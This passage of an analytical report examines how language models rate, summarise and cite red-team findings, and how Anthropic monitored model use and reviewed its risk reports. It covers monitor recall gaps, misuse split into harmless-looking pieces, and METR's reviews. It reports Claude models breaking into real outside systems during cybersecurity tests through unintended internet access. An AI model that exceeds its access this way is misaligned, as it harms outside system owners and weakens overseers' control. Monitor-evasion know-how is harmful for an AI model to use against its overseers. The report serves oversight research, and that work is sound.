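Part of the difference comes from which findings people checked. Anthropic sent the highest-severity findings to reviewers first, so the early agreement rate couldn't show much about low ratings. The November table, by contrast, includes only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes reporting high and critical findings, so a finding that reviewers downgraded may be less likely to appear in the table.

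The numbers fit this explanation. In the November table, 96% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical kept one of those levels, compared with 69% of those confirmed as real in May. The table also contains only 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, fewer than reviewers had already confirmed as real by May. Anthropic has removed duplicates and the ratings may have improved, so selection may not explain the whole gap. But the 96% is still a poor basis for predicting how often reviewers would confirm the ratings in the unreviewed backlog.

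The people checking the ratings also had information that the model lacked. Claude rates a finding when it first analyzes it, before any outside review (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). For a flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates automated workflows, Mythos described an attacker controlling other users' workflows and rated it critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 (low) because the attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential and could reach only workflows they knew about. A more careful reading of the code might not have revealed how people set up the software.

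Better context may reduce this kind of error. OpenAI's Codex Security tool builds an editable description of what a system does and what it trusts. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the tool had cut the rate of findings with overstated severity by more than 90% during testing. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so the remaining rate is unknown.

The third reason is that experts disagree with one another. Mythos rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as critical, a security firm rated it high, and MinIO's maintainers settled on medium. The choice of expert can also change the overall result. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers know their own software best, but they also have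 to fix the flaws, which may give them a reason to favour lower ratings. A product team rating failures in its own chatbot would be in the same position. Where ratings differ, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer.

Experts don't reliably agree even with their own earlier ratings. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users, and 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again nine months later. Of those 59, 68% gave different severity ratings the second time. Each person rated about four vulnerabilities, so if changing one severity level was enough to be counted, a 25% chance of changing any one rating would produce that percentage. Even so, a model that matched an expert's ratings 90% of the time might match them more often than the expert would when rating again.

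None of the published comparisons can show which of Feng's three mistakes, if any, accounts for Mythos's inflated ratings. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), Garrity notes that the ledger gives severity levels but not the CVSS metrics behind them. The model, the firms and the maintainers may not have used the same method to rate severity.

### How inflation buries a real finding

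Overrating looks like the safer mistake, and it often is when reviewers have time to read every finding above a certain level. The trouble starts when they don't. Suppose a red team has six findings, sorts them by a model's score, and has time to review four:

| Place | Finding | Model's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent writes an email containing the customer list but never sends it | 9.6 | 3.1 |
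| 2 | Agent claims to have deleted the backups but ran no command | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Agent makes a transfer with a payment tool that isn't connected to a bank | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Agent reveals the names of its internal tools | 9.2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | Agent emails the customer list to an outsider | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 6 | Agent shows one customer another customer's orders | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The reviewers stop after the fourth finding and never reach the leaked customer list. The model rated the leak correctly, but the leak came fifth because the model rated the four findings above it too high. An audit that checked only whether real critical findings had received a critical rating would have missed those errors.

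The order changes because the three mistakes raise scores more for findings with dramatic possibilities and missing facts. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the order unchanged, at least until scores reached the maximum of 10. Using levels instead of scores wouldn't help, because the first five findings would all be "critical" and their order would depend on something arbitrary, such as the date.

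In the November figures, Claude rated 302 findings critical. If reviewers could check only 100 of these and picked them at random, about 56 would be critical by the firms' standard, whereas all 100 would be if the ratings were accurate. Reviewers wouldn't reach the 19 critical findings that Claude had rated lower until they had checked all 302.

The 209 flagged transcripts in the invented campaign included nine severe failures and 200 false alarms. If a model rated all nine failures and 20% of the false alarms as critical, there would be 49 "critical" findings, and a reviewer with time for 20 would read fewer than four of the nine severe failures on average. If the model overrated only 2% of the false alarms, there would be 13 critical findings, and the reviewer could read them all.

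### Which way red-team ratings err

Models could also rate the severity of red-team findings too high, but the little direct evidence is mixed. *RedDarwin* (2026) had a model and two people score the same 100 attack replies from 1 to 5. The model gave the top score, which counted as a successful attack, to 47% of replies, while the two people gave it to 42% and 45%. The model's rate was slightly higher, but the score concerns attack success more than harm. The small general-purpose judges that Gao tested erred the other way and missed many harmful replies. A tool that computes severity from a judge's score would give those replies low ratings.

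*PAST2HARM* (2026) compared GPT-4o's severity scores directly with human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.87. But a rank correlation measures only how similarly two raters order the items, so it would be just as high if GPT-4o had scored every item two levels too severely.

Ratings of red-team findings may show a different pattern from ratings of bug reports. Researchers who write for a bounty usually earn more for more severe flaws, so their reports tend to stress what could go wrong. A raw transcript lacks this emphasis, so possible harm might influence the model's rating less. That influence could return if the model rates a write-up by the attacking model instead of the transcript. Missing information, however, may be a bigger problem for red teams, because a transcript seldom records what permissions the agent will have after release.

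A useful study would need findings from every severity level, including low ones and attacks that the judge marked as unsuccessful. A simple random sample of 300 transcripts from the invented campaign would have only a 14% chance of including a severe failure, so the researchers would have to oversample suspicious transcripts and correct for that when estimating rates.

At least two experts would then rate each finding without seeing each other's ratings or the model's. They could rate it twice, first from the transcript alone and then with a description of where the company will use the system. If the model disagrees with the experts' first ratings, it has probably misread the evidence. If it agrees with the first ratings but not the second, it lacked information, and a better model wouldn't fix that. Having the experts repeat some ratings months later would show how much agreement is reasonable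 to expect.

The results should include a full table like Anthropic's, because a single agreement rate can hide both findings wrongly rated critical at the top of a queue and truly critical ones further down. They should also include the share of truly severe findings that reviewers would reach in the time they have. Software research also lacks this evidence. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of 23 studies, found no controlled comparison of models and human experts that used analysts' decisions as the outcome.

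## Experiments on whether a summary changes the decision

A summary with a perfect faithfulness score can still lead readers to a different decision than the full findings would have. To test for this, researchers can compare decisions made from the full findings with decisions made from the summary.

In one example, a model summarised an earnings call by the defence company Lockheed Martin. Managers said on the call that they couldn't yet quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, and warned that older programmes might still cause problems. The summary listed Golden Dome as part of "the main new upside" and left out the warning about older programmes. A second model, acting as an investor, was neutral about the shares after reading the full transcript but expected them to rise after reading the summary.

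The example comes from *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be the most direct test of this problem so far.

### Counting flipped decisions

Lee and colleagues used 297 earnings-call transcripts and the section of each of 300 quarterly filings in which managers discuss the results, all from large US companies in 2025. A model compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, each read either the source or the summary and estimated the chances that the share price would fall by more than 5% over the next quarter, rise by more than 5%, or stay in between. The researchers averaged the estimates from three runs and counted the most likely outcome as the decision.

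A *decision flip* is a case in which the summary leads to a different decision from the full source. For *N* documents,

flip rate = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[decision from summary *i* ≠ decision from source *i*],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match.

Some decisions would change even without a summary, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Lee and colleagues measured this by having each model read the full source again, which changed 7.0% of decisions on filings and 5.7% on calls. Plain summaries by GPT-5.4 mini changed 31.5% of decisions on filings and 24.9% on calls. Summaries by the three other models they tested also changed more than twice as many decisions as rereading did.

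The flip rate counts a change from "neutral" to "rise" the same as a change from "fall" to "rise", and it leaves out changes in confidence that don't alter the decision. The researchers therefore also measured the shift in probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities. If the probabilities are 10% for a fall, 60% for neutral and 30% for a rise with the source, and 5%, 50% and 45% with the summary, the decision is still neutral but the shift is 0.15. The average shift was 0.153 for plain summaries of filings, compared with 0.050 for rereading.

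In a smaller test on 150 documents, lengthening the summaries to 40 bullet points still left the flip rate well above the rereading rate. Two models' summaries of the same document also led to different decisions about a quarter of the time.

### The missing caveats

To find out what the summaries had left out, Lee and colleagues had a model split each source into single facts and label each one as headline, context or boilerplate. Headline facts stated the main result, and context facts affected how to read it. "Sales rose 12%" would be a headline fact, and "mostly because of one large order" would be context. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Summaries of medical research also often omit limits on a finding.

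The researchers then took the summaries that had flipped a decision and added back some of the omitted facts. For filings, restoring context recovered the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts recovered it in 16% to 19%, so roughly half of the recoveries with context might have happened after adding almost any facts, or because the model changed its answer on another reading. For calls, the figures were 33% with context and 19% to 27% with other facts.

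The loss of caveats therefore seems to be a cause, but probably not the only one. Summaries of calls mostly kept their context and still flipped a quarter of decisions. The labels are also somewhat biased towards this explanation. The labelling model had to label a fact "context" if removing it would change how the decision model interpreted a headline result, so it chose facts that it already predicted would affect the decision.

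### Asking for context and comparing two summaries

Lee and colleagues tried several ways to reduce flips, all with about the same length limit:

| What the decision model read | Flips, filings | Flips, calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summaries of separate chunks, joined together | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Two models' plain summaries, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
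| A summary written to preserve context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, checked against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The prompt for context told the model to keep the comparison that gives each number its meaning and any caveat that would change the interpretation. This clearly helped with filings, but the improvement for calls was small enough to be due to chance. The prompt also told the model that another model would make an investment decision from the bullets, and that the summary should preserve that decision. Some of the gain may have come from telling the model what the summary was for, which a red-team prompt could easily do too.

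The last method starts with two summaries by different models, both written with the context prompt. A third model, acting as an agent, looks for claims that appear in only one summary or differ between the two. It makes at least four checks, searching the source for the relevant passages and reading them. It then picks the summary that overstates less or, if they overstate about equally, the one that covers more. In the Lockheed Martin case, it picked the other model's summary, which had kept both qualifications, and the decision was neutral again.

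This method had the lowest flip rates, but its advantage over a single summary written with the context prompt wasn't statistically significant. The agent has to choose one summary and leave it unchanged, because in early trials its edits tended to make the summaries worse. The agent can catch a caveat that only one summary dropped, but if both leave out the same severe failure, it has no disagreement to check.

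One result suggests that a good summary can change a decision for the better. Lee and colleagues tried the method in a commercial product that forecasts share prices, and measured how well its predictions matched the companies' actual returns. The measure was 8.3% higher with the checked summaries than with the full documents, and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries. These figures imply that the measure was about 13% lower with plain summaries than with the full documents. The paper gives only relative changes for the product, and they cover just three quarters.

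### The same test for a release decision

Suppose a red team tries 80 times to make an agent email a customer list to an outsider. The team succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts with the safety filter off and in none of 40 with it on. The company plans to release the agent with the filter on.

| What the decision maker reads | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| The full findings | Release with the filter on |
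| "The agent emailed the customer list to an outsider in 12 attempts, only when the safety filter was off." | Release with the filter on |
| "The agent emailed the customer list to an outsider in 12 attempts." | Hold the release |

Both summaries are faithful, but the second changes the decision. Leaving out the same condition can also make a system look safer than it is. If the company planned to release the agent without the filter, "none of 40 attempts succeeded" would be true of the filtered tests, but a reader could approve an agent that fails 30% of the time. A study should count mistaken rejections and mistaken approvals separately, because the former delay a product while the latter put customers' data at risk.

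A company could run this test on individual findings by asking three groups of people whether to repair each one before release. The first and second groups would read the full evidence, and the third would read only the summary. Comparing the first two groups would show how often people disagree when they read the same evidence. If the second group differed from the first on 10 of 100 findings and the third differed from the first on 24, the summaries would account for roughly 14 of those 24 differences.

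Lee's flip rates can't replace such a test, because the decision makers were models and the subject was finance. The models were also instructed to use only the text they were given, whereas a release manager can ask an engineer whether the filter was on. But each of Lee's summaries covered a single document, so a summary of a whole campaign might lose even more caveats.

### How summaries influence people

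Experiments with human readers have mostly used shopping decisions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane et al., 2025) compared people who read product reviews with people who read model-written summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original review. The paper describes this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%.

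The effect is large partly because of how the researchers chose the examples. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that every summary in this experiment had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The result therefore shows how much a distorted summary, rather than an average one, can sway people. Across all the models and texts they tested, about 26% of summaries changed the sentiment of the source, and not always to a more positive one. The experiment also had no human-written summaries for comparison.

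A summary can change a text's tone without distorting it. An earlier version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) includes a review by a customer who liked many things about a tablet but returned it. A classifier rated the review neutral and its summary negative, but the summary was arguably closer to the customer's final verdict.

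The order in which people read things also matters. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products from their descriptions, then rated them again after reading an AI summary and again after reading four customer reviews. Some participants read the summary first, and others read the reviews first. The researchers had made a positive and a negative version of each summary, so the summary contradicted the reviews in half of the combinations. The results imply that a summary moved opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and they could undo a first impression created by the summary.

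Putting two or three transcripts of severe failures before the summary in a red-team report might reduce the summary's influence, although a transcript of an attack on an agent is much harder to read than four short product reviews.

Participants often didn't notice how much the summary had affected them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5%. Negative summaries also had more influence than positive ones, so an inflated severity rating on the first page could be hard to correct later.

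Red-team reports usually give verdicts and reasons as well as summaries, and the verdicts and reasons can mislead people when the model is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an AI fact-checking assistant. When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people with no help. When it was right, the same information brought their accuracy to about 85%, and they were the least likely to reject its verdicts. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI's predictions more often, but mostly when they were wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed.

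Expertise helps people somewhat in resisting wrong AI output. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and online crowd workers AI-generated labels for tutoring decisions. When a label was wrong, the crowd workers were also wrong 76% of the time and the tutors 66%. People who saw no AI labels made significantly fewer of these mistakes.

### Cases where AI help did no harm

The largest experiment involving real decisions found almost no effect. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied reviewing at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. One policy barred reviewers from using language models, and the other let them use models to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Among papers whose authors had agreed to either policy, the organizers randomly assigned 1,686 to the first and left the other 15,191 under the second. The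 acceptance rate was 27.0% without models and 26.5% with them. Average scores were also nearly identical, and reviews were about 7% longer when reviewers could use models.

This result is reassuring about limited help from models, where a person still reads the source and makes the judgment. It is weaker evidence about whether individual decisions changed, because the acceptance rate would stay the same if models caused 100 papers to be accepted and another 100 to be rejected. The experiment also compared policies on model use rather than actual use. In a later survey, 22.5% of the reviewers who weren't allowed to use models said they had done so anyway.

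The evidence that summaries save time is weak. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient's heart failure. They averaged 9.45 minutes with a summary and the full record, and 10.30 minutes with the record alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a useful saving. Some physicians benefited more than others.

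Human summaries have faults too. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated patient records, which clinicians took a median of just over seven minutes to read before they began summarizing. GPT-4's summaries scored slightly lower overall than the clinicians' (7.00 out of 10 against 7.39) but were less likely to omit important information. A human summary may be the fairer comparison for a red-team campaign that is too large to read in full. The study rated the quality of the summaries but didn't test whether doctors would make better decisions from them.

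## What organizations report from their own use

Researchers test a summary or verdict against a reference, such as the source text, a human label, or the decision of someone who read the full document. A company that uses a model to read its own traffic usually has no such reference, because nobody else has read the traffic.

Company accounts can still show things that experiments can't, because some cover hundreds of millions of transcripts instead of a few hundred, and because people acted on the results, for example by banning users or changing a published risk rating. But they can only describe failures that somebody eventually found, just as Anthropic's severity figures for Mythos covered only reviewed findings. If one company's monitor catches every case of misuse and another's catches half, both can truthfully report that they dealt with every case their monitor flagged.

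Much of the detailed public material comes from Anthropic or from outsiders who reviewed its reports. None of it is about a red-team report written for a release decision, though some of the transcripts came from red-teaming.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic launched computer use, which lets a model operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on a website. A user who asks the model to click a button may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately can't easily tell the two apart, because the harm lies in the pattern of requests.

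Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's solution in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure that records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language.

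Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt. In the second stage, a model reads a batch of them, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks the activity down by type, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions that a reviewer can look up. The prompt also defines several levels of harm, with examples. The model assigns one of these levels, and staff use it to decide which reports to read.

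The prompt includes an instruction to flag anything obviously harmful, even if it isn't on the list. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't cover. A judge that only compares a reply with the attack's stated goal could miss unexpected harmful behavior like this.

Anthropic's safeguards staff compared first-stage summaries with the original interactions, which came from internal red-teaming and real use. For each summary, they answered "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" to whether it was accurate and whether it was complete. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough, counting answers of "Yes" or "Mostly".

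These figures look far better than the result of Ramnath and colleagues, who found a hallucination in 70.3% of conversation summaries, but the models, prompts and standards all differed. A summary that gives the wrong colour for a button would fail Ramnath and colleagues' stricter standard but could still pass Anthropic's. The looser standard suits triage, where a reviewer only needs to know whether to open the transcript, but it is too loose for a report whose readers will never open it.

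The percentages also combine red-team and ordinary traffic, so the results on red-team traffic alone could be worse. A current model would probably do better on the same test.

### Checking the second stage

A second-stage report can be wrong even if every summary it draws on is right, because the model has to decide which of several hundred interactions to mention and what they show together. Errors in the summaries also carry over into the report. At Anthropic's rates, a batch of 300 summaries would include about 12 that were too inaccurate for judging harm and 6 that were too incomplete.

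Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage is harder to measure. Anthropic's reviewers checked it as they used it. They first read the report on a user. If they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's interactions. The reviewers found the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns", but Sumers and colleagues give no percentage.

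A random sample can show whether the cited interactions are typical, but it often misses rare ones. If 3 of a user's 300 interactions are harmful, a random 20 have only a 19% chance of including any of them, so the reviewer depends on the model to cite them.

Because this procedure starts from flagged items, it catches false alarms better than misses. Anthropic measured the precision and recall of the harm levels against its reviewers' judgments and used the results to improve the prompt, but Sumers and colleagues don't report the figures. If those judgments cover only users someone investigated, the recall figure leaves out every violator whose report looked innocent.

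Excluding activity by known red-teamers, the most harmful behaviour the team had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This may well have been the worst that occurred, but the evidence for that comes largely from the same monitoring system that would have had to detect anything worse.

The second stage would be harder for a red team that copied this design, because Anthropic's typical batch covers one user, while a red-teaming campaign mixes many goals and techniques.

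### 133 million exchanges, 92 transcripts read

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which assesses whether the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, includes a much larger search. The figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 vendor-vetted people gave feedback on the models. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the period and flag harmful biological content.

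| Group | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in the affected period | About 133 million | |
| Transcripts flagged as high risk | 1,197 | 92 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| From other deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All others | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially "dual-use", meaning the information could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

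Only a model could have done the first step, because one person reading for 40 hours a week, at ten seconds an exchange, would need nearly 180 years to read them all. Reading the 92 transcripts at two minutes each would take about three hours.

The strength of the search as evidence depends mainly on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. The Next Web gives no recall figure and mentions no check of the unflagged chats. The model flagged about nine transcripts per million exchanges. The share of transcripts it flagged was higher, because a transcript can contain several exchanges.

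Reading the human turns is a sensible way to look for bad intentions. It works less well when someone splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces, because the model's replies may show more clearly what the pieces add up to.

Anthropic may already have the data to roughly estimate recall. Red-teamers were trying to elicit harmful content, and Sonnet 5 flagged 378 of their transcripts. Dividing that by the number of red-team transcripts that actually contained harmful biological content would show how often the model recognizes it, at least when the attacker isn't trying to hide from a later search.

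Real misuse could also go unnoticed in the red-team transcripts. In a footnote, Anthropic says that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough for such misuse. Someone in that role could have asked for dangerous information as part of the job.

Even with nothing clearly concerning in the 30 transcripts that were read, the full group of 378 could contain as many as 34 concerning ones, at 95% confidence. Anthropic may have had other reasons to trust the remaining 348, such as records of who was working on which exercise, but one person could have settled the question by reading them in about a day and a half.

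### Failures that came to light late

Anthropic said the classifier gap pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Such an issue can lead a risk assessment to count a safeguard that is not fully in place. Anthropic's previous report, the February 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk from existing types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed real-time classifiers among the safeguards, although they had been off on the feedback platforms for about nine months.

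The August report says the February report omitted those platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since changed its February rating to "low". Checking the February report against the evidence used to write it would not have revealed the omission, because that evidence didn't cover the platforms either.

Something similar happened with agent transcripts. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems because they had internet access that Anthropic hadn't intended to give them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the models had this access 141,006 times and broke in three times, and that Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar says the earliest incident then known dated from April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days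 after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Three break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a campaign of 20,000 transcripts would have a 65% chance of containing no break-ins, so even a perfect report on it would probably have included no warning.

The retrospective review also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. A better judge would not have found it in the first review, because the search didn't include those transcripts.

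Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for closer review. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check on its recall, but only for the kinds of incidents Anthropic already knew to look for.

Written findings can also reach people late. Anthropic's August report describes researchers who followed an agent's work through scores and summaries and learned late of a concern the agent had written down.

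### An outside reader's verdict

A company's risk report is a summary for decision makers, and METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's. In October 2026, METR examined the claim that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Roughly, a model is misaligned when it acts on reasoning that an informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable.

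Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

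The company and the reviewers both arrived at a rating of "low", so the report would get a perfect score on a test that counted only changed decisions. But the reasons for the rating matter for the next decision, because an argument from limited capabilities stops working once the company trains a sufficiently capable model, while good safeguards might still work for that model. Someone who saw only the rating wouldn't know when to reconsider it.

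The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader of the public version could have known that some material was missing, but not whether it was reassuring or worrying. A company might withhold either kind because it would help attackers or competitors. Checking the published claims more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the problem was an omission.

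Anthropic also had a model look for this kind of gap. According to The Next Web, it gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. After 24 minutes, the model judged the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but made several criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
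- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment, although a less detailed account could have appeared.

Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

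Of the practices in these accounts, this one comes closest to testing a finished report for omissions, and it found some that matter. Its main weakness is that nobody has reported what the model missed. The model's output also disclosed a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. The public now knows that the redacted incident exists and that one reader with access thought it was important.

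### Access and redaction

Giving a reviewer more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

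METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions and to disclose when they depended heavily on redacted material. But the assessment also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so public readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

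*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that readers may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to see enough of the evidence to judge for themselves what it means. Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders assess whether the evaluators are any good. Cotra accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible. They are usually less of an obstacle inside a company, where an executive deciding on a release can ask to see the transcripts.

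In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report, but it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". A reader who had only the total would have no reason to suspect this mistake, which anyone with the individual answers could find in minutes.

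## Checking what the report says

An auditor can check whether the transcripts support each statement in a red-team report. This won't reveal failures that the report leaves out, so finding those requires a separate check.

### From a claim to its transcripts

The audit has five steps:

1. List the claims, including those in headings, tables and the summary on the first page. A sentence that makes two claims gets two entries.
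2. Mark the claims that the decision rests on. A claim belongs in this group if the decision maker would act differently if it were false.
3. Open the transcripts cited for the marked claims, and read enough around each passage to see who was speaking and what happened next.
4. Check the quotation, the count, the scope and the severity.
5. Record each correction with the old wording, the new wording and the reason, then fix the claim everywhere it appears.

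The fourth step takes the most care. A quotation should appear word for word in the transcript and come from the speaker the report names. For an agent's actions, the evidence is the record of its tool calls. The checker should recalculate the count from the verdicts. Checking the scope means comparing the claim with the conditions of the attack, such as the language, the settings and the attacker's access. The severity rating should reflect what the attack achieved. The form that Feng and colleagues designed separates this from what the attack might have led to.

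Comparisons need their own entry in the list, because two correct numbers can support a false conclusion. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, give an invented example in which an AI research agent reports a score of 58.1 for a new method and 52.3 for the old one. Both scores are right, but they come from different versions of the test. A reviewer who reruns the new method gets 58.1 again and misses the problem. In the example, comparing the two settings takes about three seconds, while the rerun takes about 40 minutes of computing. A red-team report could contain the same mistake if it credited a repair with cutting the attack success rate from 12% to 4%, when the safety filter was off in the first test and on in the second.

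Marking the important claims keeps the work manageable. If a decision rests on 12 claims and each cites three transcripts, reading the transcripts at two minutes each takes 72 minutes. Academic peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested a similar approach, in which they would let AI check minor citations and personally check those critical to a paper's argument.

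### What a citation has to contain

A link to a whole transcript is rarely enough, since an agent's transcript can be as long as a book. A usable citation gives the exact passage and its location. If the claim contains a count, the citation also needs the number of transcripts behind it, a list of them, and the denominator, with a rule for what the denominator includes. The table rewrites an invented finding on these lines:

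| | Weak finding | Checkable rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent leaks customers' personal data | The agent gave the attacker a customer's home address |
| How often | Repeatedly | In 3 of 40 attempts |
| What the denominator includes | Not stated | Every attempt in Polish, including those that ended in an error |
| Conditions | When attacked in Polish | Attacker logged in as another customer, safety filter on |
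| Evidence | "See transcripts" | Transcript 4127, turn 9, with the agent's reply quoted in full; also 4130, turn 6, and 4188, turn 11 |
| Severity | Critical | High, or critical if the agent can look up every customer's address |

If any line of the rewrite is wrong, an auditor can show it. The weak version is so vague that almost any transcript in which the agent revealed something would seem to support it.

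Models often produce citations that look right but don't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) checked the citations in web research reports by 14 models. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. When models were allowed to do more research, with a limit of 150 tool calls instead of 2, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

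The scoring was strict. The grading model counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support all the uncited sentences before it. Transcripts are also easier to cite than web pages because they are fixed files that the red team already has. The rates for red-team reports could therefore be much better, but an auditor who only checks that a link opens a relevant transcript would miss most errors of this kind.

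Copying passages word for word avoids many of the errors that summarizing introduces. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three research systems whose agents pass material to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages that one component copied from a source were misleading out of context. When the same component summarized several documents at once, 62% of the sampled sentences had a mistake, such as an unsupported statement or a missing citation. The automatic method behind these figures agreed with human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences, but the gap is too large for that to explain. A simple program can also confirm that a copied passage appears at the cited location, but it can't do this for a paraphrase.

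A citation can be accurate and still mislead, because the writing model may have picked an unusually dramatic transcript. The citation should therefore list every transcript included in the count, so that the auditor can open some at random instead of the one the report quotes. If a finding claims 12 successes and 6 of them are false alarms, an auditor who opens 4 of the 12 at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one false alarm.

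### Counting with queries and reading with models

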